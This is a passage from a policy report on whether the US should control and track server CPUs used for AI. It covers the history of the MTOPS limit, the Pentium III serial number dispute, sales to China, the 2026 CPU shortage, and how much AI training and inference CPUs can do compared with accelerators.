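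The result would be very different for CPUs, because there is no sign yet of smuggling on that scale. If one company secretly collected 4,000 of the 64-core Xeons described earlier, roughly enough to reach the BIS limit on remote access, its chips would account for about 19% of the alarms in a registry of 17 million server CPUs. In a registry that also included PCs, they would account for about 1.3%, and officers would investigate about 75 honest owners for every smuggled chip.

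The 4,000 alarms would probably be clustered, though. Chips that train a model together have to be close together or well connected, and a registry might show that one dealer had sold many of them. A single visit could then resolve thousands of alarms. Large data centres also hold many server CPUs in one place, so BIS would need far fewer visits than there are chips to check. It would spend most of its time on the 43% of servers that go elsewhere.

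## What controlling ordinary processors has cost before and would cost now

The United States has tried before to control computers by their speed. Between 1992 and 2002 it raised its main limit almost a thousandfold because ordinary processors kept reaching it, and government auditors found that buyers could get around the limit by linking unrestricted machines. Those controls seem to have cost American companies few sales, but Intel and AMD now depend heavily on Chinese customers. Most claims about what controlling CPUs would cost today are predictions.

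### A limit that chased the market

In the 1990s US officials feared that China, Russia and other countries would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft. They measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Like TPP, this was a calculated maximum, not a test result. Exporters needed a licence to send a machine above the MTOPS limit to a country of concern.

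*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history written for Congress, begins with a limit of 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in 1992. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for Western Europe or Japan, and could sell almost nothing to Iran or North Korea. China, Russia and India were in the third tier, where military buyers at first faced a lower limit than civilian ones.

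| Year | Limit for countries such as China (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilians |
| 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilians |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings, and four or five of them came between 1999 and January 2002, when officials were trying to keep the limit just above the machines that companies sold in large numbers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the audit agency of Congress, explains how they chose 28,000 MTOPS. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Officials expected a 6,100 MTOPS processor that autumn and widely available eight-processor computers with 26,000 MTOPS early the next year, so they chose a slightly higher limit, which lasted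 less than five months.

By 2004 a typical new desktop computer scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least three times the 1996 limit for military buyers. A given speed was still just as useful to a weapons designer. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the well-known example of the F-22 fighter, which engineers designed on a 958 MTOPS Cray supercomputer.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that Defense Department officials said they had based the 190,000 limit on the market and on what the government could control, not on military uses. Computers at or below that speed met 98% of the department's own military computing needs, so the limit no longer covered most of the uses that had originally caused concern.

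### Clusters of unrestricted machines

The 2000 report called the controls "ineffective" in its title, mainly because they applied to individual machines. Researchers had linked personal computers and other readily available parts into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. A foreign buyer could import every part of such a cluster without a licence. An analysis by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

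Clusters were not a perfect substitute. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build clusters, but running them was harder. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Government departments disagreed about how much this mattered. The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster was not comparable to a single fast computer, while the State Department argued that clusters had made effective control impossible.

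In 2002 GAO criticised the government for relaxing the limit too soon. The White House had justified raising it to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers of about that speed, each with 32 Intel Itanium processors, but only one of the ten was making them. GAO added that the higher limit would let countries buy machines they had found difficult to build themselves.

The two criticisms are compatible. A determined buyer could get round the limit, but this took skill and time, and the United States gave up that delay when it raised the limit. Nobody knows how long the delay was. GAO complained repeatedly that the government had not worked out which countries could use fast computers for which weapons, so it is unclear from the record whether the controls slowed any weapons programme.

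Tracking computers after export was also difficult. A 1997 law required officials to check on fast computers sent to countries such as China. China allowed no checks until 1998, and after that its government decided when they could take place. By January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding, some for computers that were by then too slow to need a licence.

Some computers still reached users the controls were meant to exclude. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a military research institute in Changsha, which later returned it. Russia reportedly evaded the rules to put 16 IBM computers in a nuclear weapons centre, and moved them out only after two years of negotiation. Location verification might have revealed such diversions earlier, but only if the new owners had let the computers respond to location checks.

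### Few lost sales

The controls seem to have done little damage to trade. American manufacturers reported losing no sales in China's tier to foreign competitors, according to GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony that summarised a September 1998 study. In 2001 exporters applied for 16 licences for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and the Commerce Department approved all but one. American companies had an advantage for a while, because the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS when the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, still had theirs at 28,000.

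These figures leave out customers who bought nothing, or bought slower machines, to avoid the paperwork. But the industry had little business in China to lose. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the United States exported $780 million of computers and components to China in 2004, about 3% of its worldwide exports of these goods.

### How the government gave up on MTOPS

US officials lifted most export controls on general-purpose microprocessors before they did the same for computers. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), which became the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), raised the limit for many civilian sales of these chips from 6,500 to 12,000 MTOPS. Less than a year later, BIS's *Revision of Export Controls for General Purpose Microprocessors* (2003) dropped the licence requirement for most of the chips and most destinations. It moved them to 3A991, the lightly controlled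 category that still covers most CPUs. BIS said it had been adjusting the limits often to avoid using scarce resources on mass-market goods.

BIS kept one important restriction, which required a licence when an exporter knew that a processor was for a military user or purpose in a country such as China. Officials would normally refuse the licence. This rule has lasted much longer than MTOPS. A list of examples in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 744* (2003), including cruise missiles and military radar, was still in force in December 2024. The rule does not restrict civilian trade, but it works only if the exporter knows who the real customer is.

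In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives as a reason that processor makers had added multimedia extensions (MMX) to cheap processors. These instructions worked on short numbers, which suited pictures and sound. MTOPS counted this work, and so overstated an ordinary computer's value for scientific calculation by as much as a factor of two. Matrix engines now have a similar effect on a CPU's TPP.

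The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counted only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = weighting × trillions of 64-bit operations per second

The weighting was 0.9 for vector supercomputers, which officials considered more useful for military work, and 0.3 for other machines. BIS set the limit at 0.75, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a machine made from ordinary processors reached at 2.5 trillion. BIS acknowledged that Chinese organisations had already built clusters fast enough to rank among the world's top 500 computers.

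Even this limit became outdated. The 64-core Xeon described earlier can perform about 5.9 trillion 64-bit operations per second. That gives a single chip an APP of about 1.8, more than twice the 2006 limit for a whole computer. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the limit again in 2016, in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*.

### What the old controls suggest about new ones

BIS can't copy the 2006 solution for AI. Counting only 64-bit arithmetic would cut the Xeon's TPP from about 3,040 to 380, which would free an ordinary server processor from control. But it would also cut the H100's from about 15,800 to 4,288, below the main threshold of 4,800. AI runs mostly on numbers shorter than 64 bits, so the government wants to control the same arithmetic that has raised CPUs' scores.

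Clusters are still partly a problem. Requiring an export licence for each chip above a certain speed still leaves large numbers of slower chips uncontrolled. The November 2026 rule on remote access does better because it adds up the chips in a data centre, but it counts only those in the controlled categories. A registry that covered the chips in question could also reveal a cluster as someone assembled it, which the 1990s system could not do.

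The comparison is also weaker because the computers restricted in 2000 often contained the same processors as unrestricted ones, only more of them, while accelerators are separate products that few people need for ordinary work. Officials can therefore control accelerators without constantly adjusting the rules for office computers, but they would lose this advantage if they added CPUs.

### The Pentium III serial number

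In January 1999 Intel announced that each new Pentium III processor would have a unique serial number that software could read. Intel wanted online shops to use the number to verify customers' identities. Owners could switch the number off, but it came back on whenever they restarted the computer.

On 25 January, Junkbusters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Privacy International announced a boycott. They argued that websites could use the number to follow people around the internet without their knowledge. Jason Catlett, the president of Junkbusters, called it "toxic to privacy". Intel gave way the same day, according to CNNfn's *Intel reacts to privacy issue* (1999), and said the number would stay off unless the user turned it on.

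The dispute continued because the setting depended on software that PC makers had to install. In February, CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999) reported that Catlett accused Intel of "sleight of hand" for promising something it did not control. Intel replied that every PC maker would have the software, on a CD if necessary. The German computer magazine *c't* then found a way to bypass the off setting, as Democracy Now!'s *Intel* (1999) discussed in March. In November, an advisory panel of the European Parliament asked members to consider legal measures to keep the chips out of Europeans' computers.

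Intel dropped the idea the following year. An anonymous source at the company said in *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette* (McCullagh, 2000) that the benefits were "not sufficient to overcome the bad rep it would give us". Willamette, which Intel sold as the Pentium 4, had no serial number. Because of the argument over privacy, it also lacked hardware support for digital certificates, a security feature that banks would have liked.

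Serial numbers later returned to server processors with little public attention. Lenovo Press' *Enabling PPIN on ThinkSystem Servers* (2024) describes the Protected Processor Identification Number (PPIN), which both Intel and AMD use. The number helps data-centre staff find a faulty processor among thousands. In *topology/sysfs*, Luck (2022), an Intel engineer, made it easier to read on Linux, the operating system on most servers. The stated purpose was "inventory control", but Luck let only the machine's administrator see the number, in case people still objected to a unique serial number.

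People were evidently much less worried about identifying a company's servers than about identifying a person's PC. A registry of server CPUs might therefore cause little protest, at least among businesses. One that included laptops would probably revive the argument over Intel's number in a stronger form, because that number was optional and mostly for shopping, while a government registry would be compulsory and would link the number to a name and perhaps a place.

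Better cryptography would only partly help. Intel processors have for years supported signatures that prove a message came from a genuine chip without revealing which one. This protects the owner's privacy, but a registry needs to identify the individual chip. A boycott would be less effective against a law than against Intel, because every American chipmaker would have to comply and customers who strongly objected would have to buy foreign processors.

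### How much Intel and AMD sell in China

CSET makes the fullest economic argument against controlling CPUs. It points out that China accounted for 27% of Intel's revenue in 2023, or about $14.6 billion. In 2024, China accounted for about 29% of Intel's revenue and about 24% of AMD's. By comparison, 3% of American computer exports went to China in 2004.

These percentages are the revenue at stake, not a forecast of losses. They cover everything the companies sell, including PC processors that no current rule restricts. Intel assigns revenue to the country where it bills the customer, so its figure includes chips that Chinese factories put into laptops sold in other countries. The companies would lose all of this revenue only if the United States banned every sale to China or Chinese customers stopped buying.

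Tracking, unlike a ban, would not forbid any sale, so it would reduce sales only if customers disliked it enough to buy something else. Some probably would. The Chinese government has long worried about hidden functions in American chips, and a location check that reported to the US government would confirm its fears. No one has measured how many customers would leave.

Requiring an export licence could do more damage, but the companies might avoid much of it by selling slower versions, as CSET expects. Judging how well that would work means looking more at the slower chips' AI performance than at Intel's accounts.

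### The shortage of 2026

In 2026 Chinese companies were competing to buy American server CPUs. *Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported in July, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Intel and AMD were signing longer purchase agreements with Chinese customers as prices surged. Demand for AI equipment had spread from accelerators to memory, networking gear and server processors. *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Chinese cloud and internet companies were accepting the kind of commitments that suppliers had once reserved for the scarcest parts.

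By July, processor prices in China had risen by more than 40% since the start of the year. Some prices were rising by more than 10% a month, and customers waited up to six months for delivery, according to InternetUA's summary of the Reuters report, *Intel та AMD укладають контракти на тлі різкого зростання цін* (2026). The agreements usually fixed the quantity for one to two years but not the price, which James (2026) also describes as open in *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers*. Buyers who accepted these terms were more worried about going without processors than about overpaying.

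The shortage extended beyond China. *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26* (Lee, 2026) reports that the server maker Inventec expected supply gaps to widen from the third quarter. Some companies would not discuss their shortages because they feared that suppliers would send the parts to someone else.

All this shows that Chinese companies still depended on American CPUs, so a restriction would hurt them. The current shortage also weakens the argument about lost revenue, because Intel and AMD could sell many of the chips that China could not buy to customers elsewhere, who would benefit from the extra supply. The chipmakers would lose more in a normal year, when they have to look for buyers.

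Demand caused the price rises, so they do not measure the cost of a control, but they give some idea of how much delay would matter. The 25 days that BIS has to consider an advance notice would add about 14% to a six-month wait, but could be most of the delivery time in a year when processors were in stock.

### Would Chinese companies switch to Chinese CPUs?

CSET worries that controls would help Chinese chipmakers in the longer term. It expects that even rules covering only the fastest CPUs would make Chinese companies fear wider restrictions and look for domestic suppliers. Those suppliers would earn more, improve their designs and eventually compete with Intel and AMD. The United States would then have less influence over China's supply of CPUs.

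Several Chinese companies design alternatives to Intel's and AMD's processors. Loongson's use its own instruction set, the basic commands a chip can carry out. Huawei's HiSilicon and Alibaba's T-Head have designed server CPUs that use Arm's instruction set. Hygon's processors are the easiest replacement for many buyers because they run the same software as Intel's and AMD's. Hygon started from designs that AMD licensed to a Chinese joint venture in 2016, and the United States restricted exports to Hygon in 2019.

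Hygon's history supports part of CSET's argument. The company kept developing processors after the restrictions, so cutting off a supplier's technology does not always stop its customer. Hygon's history also shows how much technology can be transferred through a licence. CSET notes that CPU designers rely more on licensed designs and instruction sets than AI chip designers do, and recommends that BIS consider controlling those licences if it continues to control CPUs. That would extend the rules to companies such as Arm, but it would work poorly against RISC-V, which needs no licence.

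It is uncertain how much difference a new control would make, because the Chinese government was already pushing buyers away from American processors. Its procurement guidelines from late 2023 steered government offices away from Intel and AMD. A company that has decided to switch for political reasons will do so whether or not BIS controls another Xeon. But many companies were still signing agreements for American processors in July 2026, at rising prices. A control might push these customers away, although a six-month wait for delivery could have the same effect.

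The prediction is plausible but untested. Testing it would require comparing sales of Chinese CPUs before and after a control, and separating the control's effect from those of the shortage and the procurement rules.

### Paperwork

In a 2003 notice, BIS estimated that a licence application takes 45 minutes to complete on paper, or 40 minutes electronically. At 45 minutes each, 10,000 applications would take 7,500 hours, about a year's work for four people. This is trivial for a company like Intel, but the estimate covers only the form, which is one part of the work of compliance.

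The exporter must work out whether the chip needs a licence, which for a CPU can depend on which clock speed is used. It must also find out who will use the chip, and may have to trace it through several resellers. These steps probably take far longer than filling in the form, but no one seems to have published a figure for them. They are harder for a small dealer in second-hand servers than for a chipmaker with a legal department.

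Chip factories would have more work too. BIS expects them to check whether a customer's design combines high-bandwidth memory with more than 50 billion transistors, which suggests a restricted AI chip. CSET explains that few CPUs use this memory, so the test would miss most of them. The factories would need another warning sign for CPUs, and might have to question customers whose designs were harmless.

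If a limit falls behind ordinary technology, private individuals also have to think about it. BIS said in 2006 that computer controls had led many people who knew nothing about export law, including users of personal computers, to seek information. It expected the new formula to mean fewer license applications and less trouble for them.

### New weaknesses in machines that have nothing to do with AI

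Any function that lets an outsider check or disable a processor gives attackers a new target. For example, most of Intel's PC processors work with a Management Engine, a small separate computer that helps companies manage their machines remotely. In 2017 researchers found flaws in it that could let an attacker run programs hidden from the operating system. Intel wrote a fix, but owners had to wait for their computer makers to distribute it.

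A location check would be less dangerous than a licence that can stop the chip. An attacker who broke the check might learn where a machine was or make the check give false answers, but the machine would keep working. An attacker who stole the keys for issuing licences might be able to stop computers in many countries, or threaten to. Stopping accelerators would interrupt AI work, but stopping CPUs could interrupt almost anything.

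A compulsory control on CPUs could cause widespread failures even without an attack. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1% of the total, and airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. That software was meant to protect the computers, and its maker had strong reasons to be careful. A CPU control would need the same kind of access to machines in banks and hospitals, and would offer their owners no benefit.

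These incidents show that the risk is real, but its size in a tracking system would depend on the design, especially on whether the system could switch anything off. A registry containing only sales records would create no new way to hack the machines, though criminals might want to steal the records to locate valuable equipment.

### The case for a narrow control

Many of these costs assume a rule that covers CPUs in general. Supporters of tracking CPUs could reply that laptops don't need to be tracked, and that a rule for only the fastest server models would cost far less. The evidence on sales from the 1990s supports this reply, since the controls did little harm to trade while they covered only a small high-end market.

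Intel's data-centre and AI division had revenue of about $15.5 billion in 2023. If China's share of this was 27%, the same as for the whole company, it came to about $4.2 billion. If the controlled models made up a tenth of that and Intel lost every sale, the loss would be roughly $420 million, or 0.8% of the company's revenue. The one-tenth is only an assumption, and would be too low if Chinese cloud companies preferred the fastest models. But even losing half of the $4.2 billion would cost Intel less than 4% of its revenue.

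| Possible cost | Rule for every CPU | Rule for the fastest server CPUs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | Puts up to about a quarter of revenue at risk | Perhaps 1% to 4% of Intel's revenue, if all such sales to China stopped | Companies report their revenue from China; the losses are predictions |
| Switch to Chinese CPUs | Strong incentive | Weaker incentive, but customers may fear wider rules | Prediction |
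| Paperwork | Reaches small dealers and private owners | Mostly chipmakers, server makers and large buyers | Official estimate for the form only |
| Security flaws | Hundreds of millions more targets a year | Far fewer, mostly with professional staff | Documented in other systems; a prediction for this one |
| Harm to banks and hospitals | Almost all of them | Those that buy the fastest servers | Prediction |
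| Loss of privacy | Owners of PCs and phones | Mostly companies | Documented protest in 1999; no measure of the harm |

CSET's argument about the fear of future restrictions is the best reply to the case for a narrow control. A Chinese company choosing processors for the next five years will consider what the United States might restrict later, not only what it restricts today. The US government could reduce this fear by promising not to restrict slower processors, but the promise would be hard to believe after several rounds of tighter controls on AI chips.

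A narrow control also becomes broader if nobody updates it. The fastest server CPU becomes an ordinary model within a few years, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover the banks and hospitals it was meant to spare. Raising the threshold would avoid this, but it would also release chips that are still as useful for AI as they were when the government first controlled them.

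## How much AI work a CPU can do

A top server CPU with a matrix engine is rated to do about a fifth as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an accelerator released in the same year. Limits in software, memory and networks make the gap wider in practice, and there is no well-known case of a large model being trained on CPUs. CPUs are more useful for running trained models, especially for one user at a time, when speed depends mostly on how fast the processor can read its memory.

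### AMX, SME and ACE

Intel's AMX is the most important matrix engine in servers today. Intel describes it as a dedicated block of hardware on each Xeon core. The core has eight storage areas called tiles, each with 16 rows of 64 bytes, enough for 512 16-bit numbers. One instruction multiplies the contents of two tiles and adds the results to a third:

16 × 16 × 32 = 8,192 multiply-accumulate steps

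The engine does 512 of these steps per clock cycle, so one instruction keeps it busy for 16 cycles. According to *CoX-MoE* (2026), AMX raised a Xeon's theoretical peak from about 18 trillion 16-bit operations per second with its vector units to about 144 trillion.

Programs often get much less than this. *HiNa-MoE* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains that AMX expects one of the two grids in an unusual order. The software has to either rearrange the numbers each time, which slows it down, or store the model's weights in an order that standard GPU programs can't use.

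Arm's version, SME, multiplies every number in one list by every number in another (an outer product) and adds the products to a grid of running totals. On Apple's M4 chip, each list holds sixteen 32-bit numbers, so one instruction does 256 multiplications and 256 additions, according to *Hello SME! Generating Fast Matrix Multiplication Kernels Using the Scalable Matrix Extension* (2024).

Apple's cores share their matrix engines. *Demystifying ARM SME to Optimize General Matrix Multiplications* (2025) found that a program gains little by using more cores once those engines are busy, and that an M4 Pro peaked at about 8.4 trillion operations per second. That is less than a hundredth of an H100's speed. Yang and colleagues report that few servers have SME (Arm's Scalable Matrix Extension) yet.

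ACE, which AMD and Intel specified in 2026, also uses outer products. It takes its inputs from the CPU's existing 512-bit vector registers, each of which holds 16 groups of four 8-bit numbers. An ordinary vector instruction in AVX10, the current standard for these registers, pairs each group in one register with one group in another, which takes 16 × 4 = 64 multiplications. An ACE instruction pairs each group in one register with all 16 groups in the other, which takes 16 × 16 × 4 = 1,024 multiplications, 16 times as many. This ratio is the "16x compute density" in the companies' white paper, quoted in Mujtaba's *AMD & Intel's ACE Partnership Significantly Boosts AI Performance*.

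Doing sixteen times the work per instruction may not make a chip sixteen times faster. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD's new ACE CPU extensions* notes that the gain will depend on how each company builds the hardware. A chip could be hardly any faster if it carried out the instruction one row at a time with the multipliers it already has.

XPU.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* estimates that ACE will add only 3% to a core's area, compared with 12% for AMX, and will speed up AI models only modestly. One reason is that ACE can't move a whole tile to or from memory at once. Compiler code that an AMD engineer submitted in July 2026, Gopalasubramanian's *[X86] Add ACE v1 (AI Compute Extensions) support*, confirms this limit, because it has to save and reload tiles row by row.

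XPU.pub therefore considers ACE less capable than the equivalent extensions for Arm and IBM Power processors. It prefers designs in which several cores share one large matrix engine, because the cores rarely all need it at the same time. Slow transfers matter less for large matrices, though, because the running totals can stay in the tile while the program works through thousands of inputs, and the transfer happens only once at the end. No one can settle the question until there is a chip to test.

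ACE may take some time to arrive. AMD (2026) lists it as a future feature in its overview of Venice, its newest server processors. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* that the full Venice range won't ship until 2027. In *x86 ACE Instructions*, HWCooling expects ACE to arrive with AMD's Zen 7 design, apparently in 2028, and finds no clear date for Intel. Unlike AMX, ACE is meant for laptops as well as servers. If both companies adopt it widely, most new PCs will eventually have a matrix engine.

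### A server CPU against an accelerator

The table compares two Intel server CPUs, the 64-core Xeon 8592+ from the earlier examples and the 128-core Xeon 6980P, with two NVIDIA accelerators. The Xeons' peak speeds are calculated assuming that all cores run at their boosted clock speed.

| | Xeon 8592+ (2023) | Xeon 6980P (2024) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 190 trillion | 419 trillion | 989 trillion | 2,250 trillion |
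| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 0.36 | 0.84 | 3.35 | 8 |
| Links to other chips (TB per second, both directions) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Rated power | 350 W | 500 W | 700 W | 1,000 W |
| Approximate price | $11,600 | $12,460 | $30,000 | $30,000 to $40,000 |

The B200 has 5.4 times the 6980P's peak arithmetic and 9.5 times its memory bandwidth. It uses twice as much power and costs about three times as much, so at $35,000 it offers 1.9 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar and 2.7 times as much per watt. Both ratios are far below Khan's older range of 10 to 1,000.

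The link figures overstate how fast CPUs can exchange data with each other. Accelerator links connect directly to other accelerators, but the CPU figures are for PCIe, whose capacity is shared with storage and network cards. Data going to a CPU in another server must pass through a network card, which is usually much slower.

The accelerators also gain more from shorter numbers. A B200 can do four times as many operations per second with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but AMX has no 4-bit mode. Current Xeons even have to convert 8-bit floating-point numbers, which DeepSeek's models use, to 16 bits before multiplying them.

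AMD's largest Venice processor has 256 cores, twice as many as the 6980P, but no matrix engine, so core count is a poor guide to how much AI arithmetic a CPU can do. TechSpot's *AMD's new Epyc Venice lineup starts at $700* (2026) gives the processor's preliminary price as $14,904.

### Has the gap narrowed?

AMX narrowed the gap once, when it arrived in 2023. The peak ratio has hardly changed in the three generations since.

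| | Intel's top CPU with AMX | NVIDIA accelerator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Xeon 8490H, 178 trillion | H100, 989 trillion | 5.6 |
| Late 2023 | Xeon 8592+, 190 trillion | H100, 989 trillion | 5.2 |
| 2024 | Xeon 6980P, 419 trillion | B200, 2,250 trillion | 5.4 |

Without AMX, the 2023 ratios would have been more than 40. Measured speeds show a similar trend. *LIA* (2025) reports 20 trillion operations per second on a fourth-generation Xeon and 40 trillion on a sixth-generation one. CPU speed doubled, but the H100's successor was also more than twice as fast as the H100. Both measurements are far below the peaks in the table, perhaps partly because each generation includes models with fewer cores.

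The gap had probably widened by the end of 2026, since accelerator makers had released newer chips and Intel had not. Intel's next Xeon, Diamond Rapids, appeared in a running server at a trade show in November but will not go on sale until 2027, according to *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo* (Roach, 2026).

Diamond Rapids will have up to 256 cores, AMX with 8-bit floating-point numbers, and 1.6 TB per second of memory bandwidth, almost twice the 6980P's, according to *Diamond Rapids*, a presentation by Sistla, Intel's chief architect for Xeon performance. Intel has not published its clock speed. If each core did as many 16-bit operations per cycle as today's cores and ran at 2.5 GHz, the chip would reach about 655 trillion operations per second. That is two-thirds of an H100's speed and a TPP of about 10,500, more than twice the main export threshold. The TPP of CPUs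 can therefore keep rising without catching up with that of accelerators released at the same time.

### Training a large model on CPUs

Suppose a developer wants to train a model using 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4, in 90 days. That is about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer's cluster must average 1.29 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

No chip runs at its theoretical peak for the whole of a training run. If an H100 averages 40% of its peak and a Xeon 8592+ averages 30%, the developer needs:

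- H100s: 1.29 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.4 × 989 × 10¹²) = about 3,250
- Xeons: 1.29 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.3 × 190 × 10¹²) = about 22,600

So each H100 does the work of about seven Xeons. With newer chips and the same percentages, the job would take about 1,430 B200s or 10,200 Xeon 6980Ps, which is a similar ratio.

The 30% figure is generous. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *KTransformers*, tested part of a language model on a 36-core Xeon with PyTorch, the most common software for AI research. PyTorch reached 5.4 trillion operations per second, 7% of the chip's AMX peak of 73.7 trillion. Their own AMX code reached 21.3 trillion, or 29%, according to LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025).

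The 29% seems to support the assumption, but Chen and colleagues calculated the peak from the chip's slower base clock speed. By the same method, the 8592+ has a peak of about 125 trillion, and at 30% of that the developer would need 34,400 CPUs. At PyTorch's 7%, the number would be nearly 150,000. These tests ran a model, so they are only a rough guide to training, which also has steps that do not suit a matrix engine.

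Memory bandwidth is one reason for the low percentages. The 8592+ can do about 530 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, compared with 295 for the H100. To keep its matrix engines busy, the CPU has to reuse each number nearly twice as often as the H100 does. Large matrix multiplications allow a lot of reuse, but other parts of training, such as updating the weights, do not.

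The network is a bigger problem. With two CPUs in each server, 22,600 CPUs would fill 11,300 servers, while 3,250 H100s would fit in about 400 servers with eight each. During training, each server processes different text, and the servers then have to combine the changes to the weights that each one calculates.

Training a model with 200 billion weights takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or word fragment), so 10²⁵ operations are enough for about 8.3 trillion tokens. If the cluster processes 16 million tokens between updates, the arithmetic for each update takes about 15 seconds. The proposed changes to the weights take up 400 GB at two bytes per weight, and the usual method of exchanging them sends about twice that amount through every server. A fast network card moves 50 GB per second, so the exchange takes 16 seconds, slightly longer than the arithmetic.

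An H100 server usually has eight such cards and could finish the exchange in about two seconds. The owner of the CPU cluster could buy more cards, run the exchange and the arithmetic at the same time, or split the model so that each server handles only some of the weights. Each option adds cost or complexity, and splitting the model also creates new delays as servers wait for one another.

The CPUs would cost about $262 million at list price, compared with $98 million for H100s at $30,000 each. Large buyers usually get discounts, but Chinese buyers in 2026 faced a price rise of more than 40%. If that rise applied to this model, the CPUs would cost at least $367 million. The developer would also have to buy 11,300 servers and their memory.

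Power would be less of an obstacle. If each two-CPU server drew 1 kilowatt, the cluster would need about 11 megawatts before cooling, compared with about 4 megawatts for the H100 servers. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the whole run would cost about $2 million, less than 1% of the price of the CPUs.

A government or a very large company could afford this, so cost alone does not rule out training on CPUs. Getting more than 11,000 servers to work together efficiently would be harder, and would require software that few people have had a reason to develop. The CPU use that CSET knew of was mainly for running existing models, not training new ones.

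### The SLIDE experiments

The CPU training method mentioned earlier, which skips the parts of a network that an input will not activate, began with a program called *SLIDE* (2019) and needed no matrix engine. The program grouped the network's units so that those likely to respond to the same input tended to be together. For each input, it looked up the right group and calculated only the units in it.

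SLIDE trained a network on recommendation data in one hour on a 44-core CPU. An ordinary training program took 3.5 hours to reach the same accuracy on NVIDIA's V100, then a leading accelerator. SLIDE was also more than ten times as fast as the ordinary program on the same CPU, which shows that the gain came from the algorithm rather than an unusually good processor.

*Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs* (2021) made SLIDE two to seven times faster by using vector instructions, storing numbers in fewer bits and using memory more efficiently. The sevenfold figure compares the new version of SLIDE with the old one on the same CPU, though some accounts give it as an advantage over the V100 GPU.

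A later version ran on several machines. *Distributed SLIDE* (2022) compared two CPU servers with NVIDIA's A100, the V100's successor. The CPUs reached the target accuracy at least seven times as fast as the A100 on a text dataset, but were slightly slower on Amazon product data. This suggests that their advantage depended heavily on the task.

All these results came from networks with very large layers. Transformers spend much of their time on other calculations, and SLIDE was not widely adopted for them. Accelerators have also improved, with the B200's peak performance about 18 times the V100's, so the 2019 results are weak evidence of how SLIDE would compare today.

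The idea of skipping unnecessary work did spread, but in a form that accelerators handle well. Many recent language models use a design called mixture of experts, in which the network contains many separate blocks ("experts") and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion for each token. The design suits accelerators because the chip still multiplies whole matrices within each expert. It has also made very large models much easier to run on CPUs.

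### Running models on CPUs alone

A language model answers a question in two stages. It first processes the whole prompt at once using large matrix multiplications, and the speed of this stage depends mainly on how fast the processor can do arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the processor must read all the weights used to compute it but does only a little arithmetic with each one, so writing speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

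CPUs have the advantage of larger memory. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same structure as DeepSeek-V3, takes up 671 GB at one byte per weight. It fits in the ordinary memory of one large server, but would normally require eight or even 16 high-end accelerators. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) puts the price per gigabyte at about $3 for server memory and about $30 for the high-bandwidth memory in accelerators. At those prices, enough memory to store the model would cost about $2,000 in a server or $20,000 in accelerators, though the memory shortage makes both prices uncertain.

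Intel engineers tested DeepSeek-R1 on a server with two Xeon 6980Ps and no GPU in *Cost Effective Deployment of DeepSeek R1 with Intel® Xeon® 6 CPU* (LMSYS, 2025). With one user, the server took 1.9 seconds to process a prompt of 1,024 tokens and then wrote 14.7 tokens per second. This is faster than most people read, but AI agents and reasoning models may write tens of thousands of tokens for one task. At this speed, 50,000 tokens would take almost an hour.

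The server's memory bandwidth limited this speed. The engineers reached 1.45 TB per second in the part of the program that handles the experts. At that rate, reading 37 billion one-byte weights for each token takes about 26 milliseconds, so even a perfect program could generate only about 39 tokens per second.

A smaller model, with 70 billion weights, ran at 13.1 tokens per second, slightly slower than DeepSeek-R1. It is not a mixture of experts, so the server had to read all its weights for each token. A model with 3 billion weights ran at 59 tokens per second on a single CPU.

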